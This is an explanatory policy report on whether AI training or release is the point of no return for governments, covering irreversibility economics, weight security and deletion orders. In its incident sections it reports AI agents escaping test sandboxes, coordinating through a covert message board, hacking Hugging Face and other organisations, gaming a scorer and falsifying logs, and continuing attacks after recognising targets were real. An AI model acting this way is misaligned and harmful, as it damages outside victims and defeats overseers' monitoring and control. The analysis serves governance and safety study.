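# Dangerous AI models: whether development or release is the point of no return for governments

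## What are the steps from training to release, and what would make one of them irreversible?

An artificial intelligence model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Its developer sets the weights through training, a computation that runs on thousands of specialised chips and can take months. Anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model. Most users reach it through a website or an app, while the model runs on machines that the developer or a cloud company controls. Some developers instead publish the weights for anyone to download.

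A few models now have abilities that could do serious damage if misused, such as breaking into computer systems. A government that wants to prevent the damage can step in before training starts, while the model is still inside the company, after outsiders have begun to use it, or after the weights are public. The later it acts, the less it may be able to do, so it matters when it can last act usefully. The two candidates are development, meaning training and testing before anyone outside the developer can use the model, and release.

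### The five steps

In April 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview in *Project Glasswing* (2026). The company said it could surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. The comparison with humans is Anthropic's own, but there is outside evidence for the OpenBSD flaw, because the system's maintainers patched it.

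Such a model can pass through five steps on its way to the public.

| Step | Who holds the weights | Who can use the model | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer | The staff who train and test it | The developer, or a government with power over the developer or its computers |
| Internal use | The developer | Staff across the company, and the company's own automated systems | The same |
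| Restricted release | The developer, sometimes on a cloud company's machines | Outside organisations that the developer picks | The developer, the cloud company, or a government that can give either of them orders |
| Hosted release | The developer, sometimes on a cloud company's machines | Anyone with an account | The same as for restricted release |
| Open-weight release | Everyone who downloads them | Anyone with enough computing power, and the customers of anyone who offers the model as a service | No single party |

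A model is least guarded at the start, because developers add safeguards (training, filters and monitoring meant to prevent harmful use) to a model that is already capable. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, the company's technical account of the model, mentions a "helpful only" version without any safeguards that existed during training. Few people can access such a version, but it is the one a thief would most want.

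Internal use can be risky enough to need its own checks. Early signs in training worried Anthropic enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before giving staff wide access, to check that the model would not damage the company's own infrastructure. Staff began using it on 24 February 2026, and the public announcement came six weeks later. The steps overlap in practice, since many outside partners had already been using the model for several weeks when it was announced.

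The restricted release covered twelve launch partners, counting the developer itself, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They reached the model through the company's own interface or through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The company chose to hold the model back, although its safety policy did not require it to. Anthropic reported that by 22 May it and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities, so a model can do a good deal of useful work without a public release. Restricted access also lets the provider keep control of the model. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) points out that a provider with a few chosen customers on a hosted service can easily update or decommission every running copy if a problem turns up.

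With hosted release, the developer can still switch the model off but no longer chooses its users, so much more depends on the safeguards. With open-weight release, the developer can't switch it off either. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) says the developer gives up the ability to control access, monitor use and roll the release back. The paper comes from staff at Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes weights itself, and Concordia AI, a safety organisation, so it is not a closed-model competitor's criticism of open release. But it also notes that the largest models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and modify, which concentrates the risk of misuse among well-resourced groups.

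A developer may plan to take these steps slowly and fail. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in 2019 in four sizes over nine months, studying the risks as it went. In 2022, Stability AI tried a similar approach with its image model Stable Diffusion by offering a hosted version before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

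### Four routes to catastrophe

The imagined model could cause a catastrophe in four ways. Outsiders could misuse it, for example by using a hosted service to plan attacks on hospitals or power grids. Someone could steal the weights and run the model without safeguards. The developer's own staff or leadership could misuse it. Or the model could act outside its developer's control, breaking into systems to pursue a goal that nobody gave it.

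METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a January 2025 post by an organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, discusses all four routes and argues that testing shortly before release does too little to address the last three. Only misuse by outsiders requires a release. Openness also affects the routes differently. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that it is a greater risk when weights are published than when they are kept closed.

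### What can be undone

"Irreversible" is hard to define. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised this problem in environmental law, which relies heavily on the idea. His *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) observes that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs one way. For an AI model, it helps to ask about four things separately.

A developer that hosts its model can end users' access to it in minutes by closing accounts or shutting down the service.

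Possession of the weights is harder to reverse. The developer can delete its own copies but not a stolen one, and it may not know that the weights were stolen.

The knowledge of how to build the model can outlast every copy of the weights, because it is held in research papers, in code and in the heads of the people who built it. But it isn't necessarily permanent. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, used the historical record and designers' recollections to argue that bomb design depends on skill that people pass on in person. If design stopped and no new generation learned it, they argued, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be "uninvented", and building them again would partly mean reinventing them. It is unclear how far this applies to AI. Losing the knowledge would take a long halt in development, and a halt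 at one company would do little while its former staff worked elsewhere.

Finally, fixing a flaw doesn't undo the harm it has already allowed. An attacker who copied medical records still has them after the software company repairs the flaw that let him in.

A step can be reversible on some of these counts and not on others. If the developer of the imagined model withdraws it from a hosted service after a month, access ends, though the developer still holds the weights and can restore it. The withdrawal doesn't undo attacks that took place during the month, and rivals may have kept some of the model's ability by training their own models on its answers (a practice called distillation). If the developer instead deletes the model straight after training and nobody has stolen a copy, possession ends, but the staff could build it again. If the developer publishes the weights, nobody can call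 the copies back, but lasting harm need not follow if software makers repair the flaws before attackers use them.

### The point of no return

Here, the point of no return is the step after which a government can no longer bring the danger back to an acceptable level. An irreversible step doesn't always meet this definition. For example, the weights of a weak model can stay available for download forever without creating an unacceptable danger. The point can also differ between governments, since one with authority over the developer may have options that others lack. Developers and governments try to decide in advance what is acceptable by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for safeguards or a halt.

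The point of no return can pass long before anything visibly goes wrong. Daniel Kokotajlo argued this in 2020, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, about the extreme scenario in which AI systems seize political control of the world. He argued that people trying to prevent a takeover should worry about the date on which they lose the ability to reduce the risk significantly, possibly years earlier. In one of his examples, a superhuman system is still confined to its developer's machines, but nobody knows how to make it safe, others are about to build their own, and there is too little time to persuade them to stop. In another, weaker systems have spread through the economy and make so much money that slowing down has become politically impossible.

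The argument applies even without a takeover. If thieves copy the imagined model and attack months later, the government's best chance to prevent the attack was before the theft. Kokotajlo's second example is harder to tie to a single step because influence is lost over years. Kokotajlo allows that the loss may be gradual and may have begun already. A point of no return is therefore an approximation, which is useful when one decision removes a large share of the remaining options at once but misleading when many small decisions remove them over time.

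### Why irreversibility raises the standard

A government that does not know whether a model is dangerous still has a reason to be more wary of an irreversible step than a reversible one. This reasoning comes from conservation economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a decision-maker who is unsure of the benefits of preserving a natural area, could learn more with time, and cannot restore the area after developing it. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, explains the idea with a forest. Preserving it this year keeps open the choice to clear it next year, which clearing it now would remove. Open weights have the same asymmetry, which Tse and colleagues call "one-directional", because a developer who keeps a model closed can still open it later but cannot then undo the release.

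Some invented numbers illustrate the effect. A developer is deciding whether to publish the weights of the imagined model. Publishing them brings benefits worth 10 in each of two periods. There is also a one-in-five chance that criminals will use the model for mass attacks, causing damage of 80, all in the second period. By the start of that period, the developer will know from further testing whether criminals would use the model this way.

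| Choice | If harmless (80%) | If dangerous (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | 20 | −60 | 4 |
| Never publish | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait one period, then decide | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Host the model now, withdraw it if dangerous | 20 | 10 | 18 |

Waiting is better than either option in the top two rows. An analyst who compared only those two would publish, since 4 is more than 0. Waiting gives up 10 in the first period, but the developer then publishes only if the model has proved harmless, and 80% of 10 is 8. Economists call the gain from waiting, here 8 minus 4, the quasi-option value. It does not depend on risk aversion, because the calculation weights each outcome only by its probability.

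The bottom row has the same odds and potential damage, but the developer can withdraw the model, so it should release at once. This row assumes that hosting brings the same benefits as publication, which favors hosting. If 20 of the 80 in damage occurred before the withdrawal, the value would drop from 18 to 14, still well above the value of waiting. The argument therefore supports caution about irreversible steps much more than it supports delaying steps the developer can undo.

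*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) has since applied this reasoning to AI. In its model, each sector of the economy decides when to switch to a powerful new technology that may turn out to be disastrous. A sector should switch once its current gain exceeds μ × λ × η × L, where μ is the current estimated probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the rate at which it would arrive, η is the chance that the sector could not switch back, and L is the value lost if it could not. As η approaches zero, so does this product, and the sector should switch as soon as the new technology produces more than the old one. When η is substantial, gradual adoption is best even for a risk-neutral planner. Under the paper's assumption that damage grows with capability, adoption should generally be slower when the technology improves faster.

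The case for waiting depends on learning something in the meantime. If the testing in the example taught the developer nothing, publishing in the second period would have an expected value of −6, so the developer would choose not to publish. Waiting would then be worth 0, and publishing at once would be better. Gans argues in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that if regulators discover harms only through real use, faster adoption is generally better, because the harms surface and people can respond. This is a good objection to waiting in general, but it is weaker against restricted or hosted release, where a developer can watch real use and still withdraw the model. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) adds that pausing to do safety research first is not always the best timing, since stronger models may make that research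 more productive and old findings may not transfer to new models. Delaying the research, however, leaves people unprotected from the earlier hazards.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for learning both from use and from the passage of time, and assume that the scale of a technology can rise but never fall. They recommend a cap on how fast it may grow, adjusted as evidence comes in. They write that restraint today preserves the option of halting tomorrow. They mean restraint in both development and deployment, so the theory alone is not enough to determine which step a government should control.

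The size of the option value in a real case is an empirical matter. The OECD chapter cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as what the forest is worth to the rest of the world. With AI, the size depends heavily on which step is irreversible, and specialists disagree about that. Tse and colleagues say it is publication of the weights. METR calls training "much less reversible" than internal use or public deployment. A developer can end internal use or withdraw a model from public service, and the risks from that use end too, but once the weights exist someone may steal them, even if nobody trains the model further.

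METR's position applies when security is not strong, and by deployment it means a hosted service that the developer can switch off. The two positions are therefore compatible, but they suggest very different policies. If the developer can keep the imagined model's weights safe, or destroy them, a government can wait for the results of training and step in before release. If the developer can do neither, or if a rival will soon train an equivalent model anyway, a government that waits until training is over may act too late.

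## Can a model cause catastrophe before it is released?

METR argues against waiting for release because a powerful model can harm people who never use it, through theft, misuse by insiders or its own actions, and may start to misbehave during training. Testing before sale works for cars, toys and drugs because the main danger is to the customer. METR accepts that such testing also helps with AI models when the danger comes from malicious users or mass adoption. But it prefers to compare powerful models with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, which need strong security long before anyone deploys them.

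Under many company policies, the main tests take place shortly before public release. By then staff may have used the model for weeks, and the tests cannot prevent any harm done in that time. The model can also be stolen before release, since a thief needs only the weights. For this reason, METR calls training less reversible than deployment.

Some safety work therefore has to come before training. METR wants developers to forecast what their next model will be able to do, and not to build one that their safeguards can't handle. It also wants them to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use at the latest, and to monitor that use. They should disclose dangerous abilities in unreleased models too, METR says, since the public can't prepare for something it doesn't know about. METR still considers testing before release probably necessary, but not enough.

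The post cited no case in which an unreleased model had harmed an outsider. In 2026, models under test broke into several outside organisations.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets, during an OpenAI test of how well its models could attack software. The agents were copies of the models that each worked through a task using software tools. OpenAI ran them inside isolated virtual computers called sandboxes, but they got out and reached the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model that the company never meant to release mainly caused the breach. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model of similar scale, were also involved.

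The test, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some of those 198 may be impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and found they could leave messages for one another in a shared internal store of software packages. OpenAI let three outside investigators, two from METR and one from the safety group Redwood Research, examine what happened next. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on this improvised message board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

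The agents attacked Hugging Face mostly to find out how the automated scorer worked, rather than to find answers. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the secret codes that the tasks required, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the codes. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

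Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of at least one. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says they also downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for cloud accounts and for Hugging Face's private network and messaging system. They went from running code on one server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the exposed data as a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, where an altered file could have reached everyone who downloaded it.

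Agents also attacked OpenAI's own network, and on 19 July they gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI reports no effect on customer data or on its products.

OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Agents began leaving notes for one another in May, during training. Late that month, an internal team saw the messages and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the package store to post messages. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

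A week later the agents' activity crashed the store. OpenAI took it offline, closed the flaws it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the crash did not understand the significance of the message board, although responders had identified it eight days earlier.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI connected the attack to its agents on 20 July, after an alert about its internal network, and said so publicly on 21 July. It stopped the tests, and by 23 July it had shut down the family of models involved and restricted access to their weights. On 29 July staff found one more saved version still running. OpenAI also paused some of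 its other training.

The outside investigation makes this account more credible, though it covered only part of the events. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment from it and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say that, apart from the removals they noted, it cut nothing important to their conclusions. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. The history of missed warnings therefore comes from OpenAI, which had little reason to exaggerate it.

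The two investigations differ on whether the agents succeeded in falsifying records of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found successful falsification, all small in scale, in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors and graders see. Both may be right if they examined different records. A regulator investigating a future incident would need to know which records it could trust.

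### Breaches at other organisations

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, across three incidents, a model broke into an outside organisation. The earliest was in April. In each test, Claude was asked to find a secret hidden on a simulated network and told that it had no internet access. It did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that supplied the test environment.

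In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7's fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. In four runs, Claude had trouble reaching the simulated target and attacked the real company instead. It took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs, Claude eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the systems were real, but it did not stop.

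Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public site. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into the company's systems. Early on, the model had written in its reasoning that uploading the package would be unacceptable on the real internet, but it then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the year on the computers was 2026.

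An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real. Anthropic sees the fact that it stopped as a sign that newer models may behave better, but warns against drawing firm conclusions from three uncontrolled incidents.

In Australia, an OpenAI agent got into a government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent was researching public spending on medicine as part of an internal test, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. When the site refused some of its requests, the agent got around the restrictions, opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*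 (2026). The agent had seen aggregate statistics and internal file names, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, objected strongly to OpenAI's delay in telling his government, which the company eventually did by emailing a public mailbox.

Agents usually misbehave without breaking into anyone's systems. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, with permission to run the models and examine their training data.

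### How much the incidents prove

The breaches were far from catastrophic. The known losses are credentials, private code and fairly small amounts of data. The agents targeted Hugging Face because it might hold information about their test, so they had little reason to destroy it. But administrator access can also be used for sabotage, so the small losses reflect the agents' goal more than the damage they could have done.

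OpenAI quotes a few agents that refused to take part because the activity was unethical, and some acted to stop the transfer of private data. But Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main attack joined it quickly. One agent objected in its reasoning to running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first went ahead as though it now had permission.

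Faulty test set-ups explain much of what happened, especially at Anthropic. Anthropic calls its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model's goals differ from those its developer intended. This is fair when the instructions gave Claude false information about its surroundings, but less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising that its target was real.

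OpenAI describes the Hugging Face attack as an "outlier scenario", a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. But the agents used previously unknown flaws to get past a barrier that OpenAI had tested. The company's own review also found that probing of forbidden systems and the more serious kinds of secret communication had increased during training. The message board began when agents needed a missing file from a protein database, and the Medicare agent was looking up health spending. Neither task was a hacking test, so stricter control of hacking tests alone would not have prevented this behaviour.

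The developers also point out that the hacking tests ran without the safeguards they give to customers. OpenAI found that its normal instructions and surrounding software can make attacks on infrastructure more than a hundred times less likely. It also says its current monitoring, in which software reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made both estimates itself, after the incident, when it knew what to look for.

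Even if the estimates are right, they support METR's argument. Developers remove safeguards during tests to measure what a model can do without them, so the least restrained version runs before release and customers get a safer one. However, if a developer can prevent most of the danger by adding safeguards it already has, testing a dangerous model need not be a point of no return.

The last defence is that the developers contained the damage. They did, but slowly.

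| Incident | First known breach | Developer discovered it | Developer began telling victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 20 July |
| Anthropic's three incidents | April | 24 July | 27 July |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | 11 August | 10 September |

OpenAI could stop its agents by ending the tests, but only once it knew what they were doing, and by then most of the attack was over. Activity dropped from 12 July, which Wijk and colleagues attribute to many agents' runs ending and to the lack of useful results. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's incidents had noticed nothing when the company contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. Hugging Face did notice, but when it investigated, commercial models refused to analyse the attack data because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it used an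 open-weight model.

Six breaches in 141,006 runs is about one in 23,500. Large developers run enough tests for breaches to occur even at that rate, and copies of the same model can fail together, as hundreds did after finding the message board.

The incidents are good evidence that models can harm outsiders before release and go undetected for days or months. The Hugging Face case is the clearest, because a model that OpenAI never intended to sell did most of the damage. The incidents are much weaker evidence that a model could cause a catastrophe before release. No agent in these cases was trying to cause mass harm, and none is known to have kept running after its developer deliberately shut it down. The incidents also didn't involve stolen weights or a malicious employee, so they don't test that part of METR's argument.

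OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot" and says its models are approaching abilities that could allow a real loss of control. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, wrote in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it might be the last such warning. Her claim is a forecast, and a small attack can't show how much warning would come before a large one.

### Models that speed up AI research

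More people can misuse a hacking model once it is public, but a model that is good at AI research may matter most while it is still secret. Its developer can use it to build a better model, which can then help build the next one. Selling access would let rivals do the same, so the developer has a reason to keep its best research model to itself.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report by Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, describes two dangers that could arise before a model is released. Apollo Research expects companies to use their most advanced systems internally first. One danger is that a company uses a misaligned model for AI research and loses control of the research. The model might leave flaws in its successors or produce work faster than people can check it. The other danger is concentrated power, because a company could use automated research to get far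 ahead of everyone else, including its government, without outsiders finding out.

How fast this could happen depends on how much of the work the model can do. Suppose a model does a share p of the research k times as fast as people would, and people do the rest at their usual speed. If the tasks are done one after another, research speeds up overall by a factor of 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k). As a hypothetical example, suppose a company normally takes 12 months to develop its next model, and its current model works ten times as fast as its staff. If the current model does half of the research, development would take about 6.6 months. If it does 90%, development would take about 2.3 months.

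| Share of research the model does | Overall speed-up | Time to the next model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1× | 12 months |
| 50% | 1.8× | 6.6 months |
| 80% | 3.6× | 3.4 months |

The work left to people soon limits the pace of research. In the bottom row, even an infinitely fast model could not speed up research more than fivefold, because staff would still do a fifth of the work. A shortage of computing power for experiments could slow research further. The share of a company's code that its models write is a poor measure of its overall pace, since writing code may not be the slowest part of the job.

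Even moderate speed-ups in AI development could disrupt a government's plans. Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before its announcement. Six weeks is about 12% of the time to a successor if each model takes 12 months, and about 40% if each takes 3.4 months. If a government first examined the model on release, the company would already have begun to replace it, possibly with the model's help.

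The OpenAI incident offers some evidence that one model's misbehaviour can affect later work, though on a much smaller scale than in Apollo's scenario. In one training task, an agent copied a hidden answer and earned a reward for it, so training reinforced the cheating. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI says this model came from the same family as Astra, its next major release, but had different final training. Agents had also planted altered software under a trusted name in the package store, though OpenAI found no evidence that anything had run it. The agents were trying to pass a test, not to influence a future model, but a model with that aim could use similar access.

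Before the breach, OpenAI monitored many of its major training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not the tests in which the breach occurred. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses software tools in a test or in reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training. This makes it easier to catch an agent breaking into a server. Monitoring would do less to stop a company that knowingly used a well-behaved model to gain power in secret, because the people reading the alerts would work for that company.

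The company could switch such a model off at any time, but it would still have the model's discoveries and any successors the model had helped to build. A government that learned of these only at release would be too late to prevent them.

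## Can a trained model be kept secure or destroyed?

A government that waits until a model is trained to decide what to do about it depends on the developer to keep control of every copy. If the model proves too dangerous to use, the developer must either destroy the weights or guard them for as long as they remain dangerous.

### What a thief needs

Someone who steals a model's weights can use it without repeating the expensive training, if they have suitable computers and enough skill to set it up. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that kind cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

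The hardware needed to run a large model is still an obstacle for most people. Moonshot, a Chinese company, recommends at least 64 specialised chips working together to run its open-weight model Kimi K3, according to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026). Even when the weights of such a model are public, most users will reach it through a cloud company, which can check who they are and log what they do. A thief who rented chips could be discovered in the same way, but an intelligence agency has its own chips and would not need to rent them.

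A thief who steals a model's weights also needs to know its architecture, the plan of how its parts fit together, to use the weights. RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights, because many more employees need to know it and an engineer can memorize it. A thief might also be able to work it out from the weights.

A thief who couldn't run the model could still publish it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that anyone who obtains the weights could remove the safeguards and redistribute the model at scale. This would have the same effect as an open-weight release.

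A model's size is one of the developer's few advantages in keeping it secure, because larger files take longer to copy. A model with one trillion parameters (the individual learned numbers), stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. Copying it over a connection of one gigabit (a billion bits) per second takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.

| Speed of the connection | Time to copy one terabyte |
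|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |

If the developer can limit outgoing traffic to the speed in the bottom row, its staff have three months to notice the theft. Experts whom RAND interviewed disagreed heatedly about such limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and caused hardly any inconvenience to legitimate users, while others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive.

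A hypothetical service that sends its customers 100,000 words a second, at six bytes a word, would need about five megabits per second. That is far less than a normal data-centre connection carries, so the service's outgoing data could be strictly limited. But a thief who got control of all that capacity could still move a terabyte in about 19 days, so the limit helps only if someone is watching for theft during that time.

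### RAND's five security levels

RAND's report introduced a scale that developers and governments now use to discuss the problem. Each level describes the attackers that a system can probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Standard commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights kept only on servers, in guarded data centres |
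| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes them hard to copy; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights stored on a completely isolated network; eight layers |

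The 32 experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top two levels, which are therefore much less certain. Some believed the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top state's priority operation.

RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. Isolating a model helps protect it from foreign governments but limits how much its developer can use it, because a model that serves customers has to be connected to them. RAND called for more research on how to run a commercial service at SL5.

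### The level developers have reached

Outsiders can only estimate how secure the leading developers are. In *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the safety organisation FAR.AI, a security researcher points out that no public source states which security level they have reached. She adds that some researchers still keep weights on their own laptops. A developer that allows this falls short of SL2.

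*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (July 2025), a set of policy proposals, judged that no company met SL3. Anthropic had tightened its security two months earlier, when it released Claude Opus 4. It said it had added more than 100 controls, including limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. It designed these to stop criminals and most insiders, but not sophisticated insiders or states that target the company specifically. RAND's SL3 makes no exception for sophisticated insiders, so meeting Anthropic's standard is not enough to meet RAND's.

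Other developers have promised less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that some commit to security against criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment. A promise can also be too vague to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's policy a score of zero for measurable security thresholds. The developer had promised to make theft "extremely difficult" for non-state attackers and eventually for states, but only once its models showed dangerous abilities, when the weights would already exist.

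Better security against criminals seems achievable. In August 2026, RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* set out 262 controls that a developer could put in place within six to 12 months. That is quick for a security programme, but a developer that starts work only when a model turns out to be dangerous could have trained its successor before the controls are ready.

Security against states will take much longer, possibly many years according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). A first draft of detailed requirements, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), appeared only in May 2026. It describes protection against attackers whose expertise is years ahead of anything publicly known. Attackers are also improving, and IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal for a national effort to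 reach that level, predicts that AI models will increasingly help groups with less funding carry out attacks.

A government that fears only criminals can reasonably demand SL3 before a developer trains a dangerous model, and then wait for the results. But nobody can yet promise to keep the weights safe from a rival state, so for a government that fears one, training the model already creates a risk.

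### Thefts and break-ins so far

No theft of a leading developer's weights has been publicly confirmed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* listed no known cases as of December 2025, and none has been confirmed in 2026. But RAND counted at least one, and arguably two, permanent leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time. The clear case was Meta's LLaMA, whose weights someone posted online in 2023 after Meta had shared them with approved researchers. The arguable case was a model from the French company Mistral.

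The lack of confirmed thefts is only weak evidence that none has occurred. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner won't find anything missing. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the major state operations they knew of had never become public.

In the best-known security failure of 2026, unauthorized users gained access to a restricted model, though no weights are known to have been taken. Members of a private online group got into Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor on the day Anthropic announced it, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, citing a Bloomberg report. They reportedly used it to build simple websites and also had access to other unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence of access beyond the outside company's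 systems, according to TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We’re investigating'*.

Anthropic could still end that access, but the group apparently did no harm only because it chose not to. A model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for the public reached strangers within a day, because a restricted release depends on the security of every partner and contractor.

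Insiders are also a security risk. Federal prosecutors have charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a device in an executive conference room to record confidential talk about the company's technology, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*. The charge is unproven. His lawyer stresses that he is accused only of illegal recording, not of stealing trade secrets or acting for a foreign government, according to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all warned their staff about approaches from spies.

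RAND designed its scale around human attackers, but the models themselves may now need to be counted as attackers too. No weights are known to have left OpenAI during the Hugging Face incident, but an agent with administrator access is in much the same position as a disloyal employee. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks governments to require developers to secure the systems they control.

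### Orders to delete a model

If a developer can't guard a model well enough, a government might order the developer to delete it. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has obtained such orders against several companies that misused personal data.

| Company | What the FTC objected to | What the company had to delete |
|---|---|---|
| Everalbum (2021) | Building face-recognition software from photos that people stored in its app, without proper consent | Photos from closed accounts, face data taken without consent, and any models developed with users' photos |
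| WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo (2022) | Collecting data from children as young as eight through a weight-loss app, without their parents' permission | The data, and any models or algorithms built with it |
| Rite Aid (2023) | Using face recognition in its pharmacies that wrongly marked customers as likely shoplifters | Customers' images and any models or algorithms derived from them |

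Rite Aid also had to tell outside companies to delete what they had received or built from its images. This requirement reflects the fact that deleting one company's copies may not be enough, but the FTC could not use the order to force the other companies to comply.

The FTC checked compliance mainly through documents. The companies had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement, file compliance reports and keep records that the commission could inspect. A false statement could lead to prosecution or heavy fines. The orders did not require an outside specialist to search the companies' computers for leftover copies.

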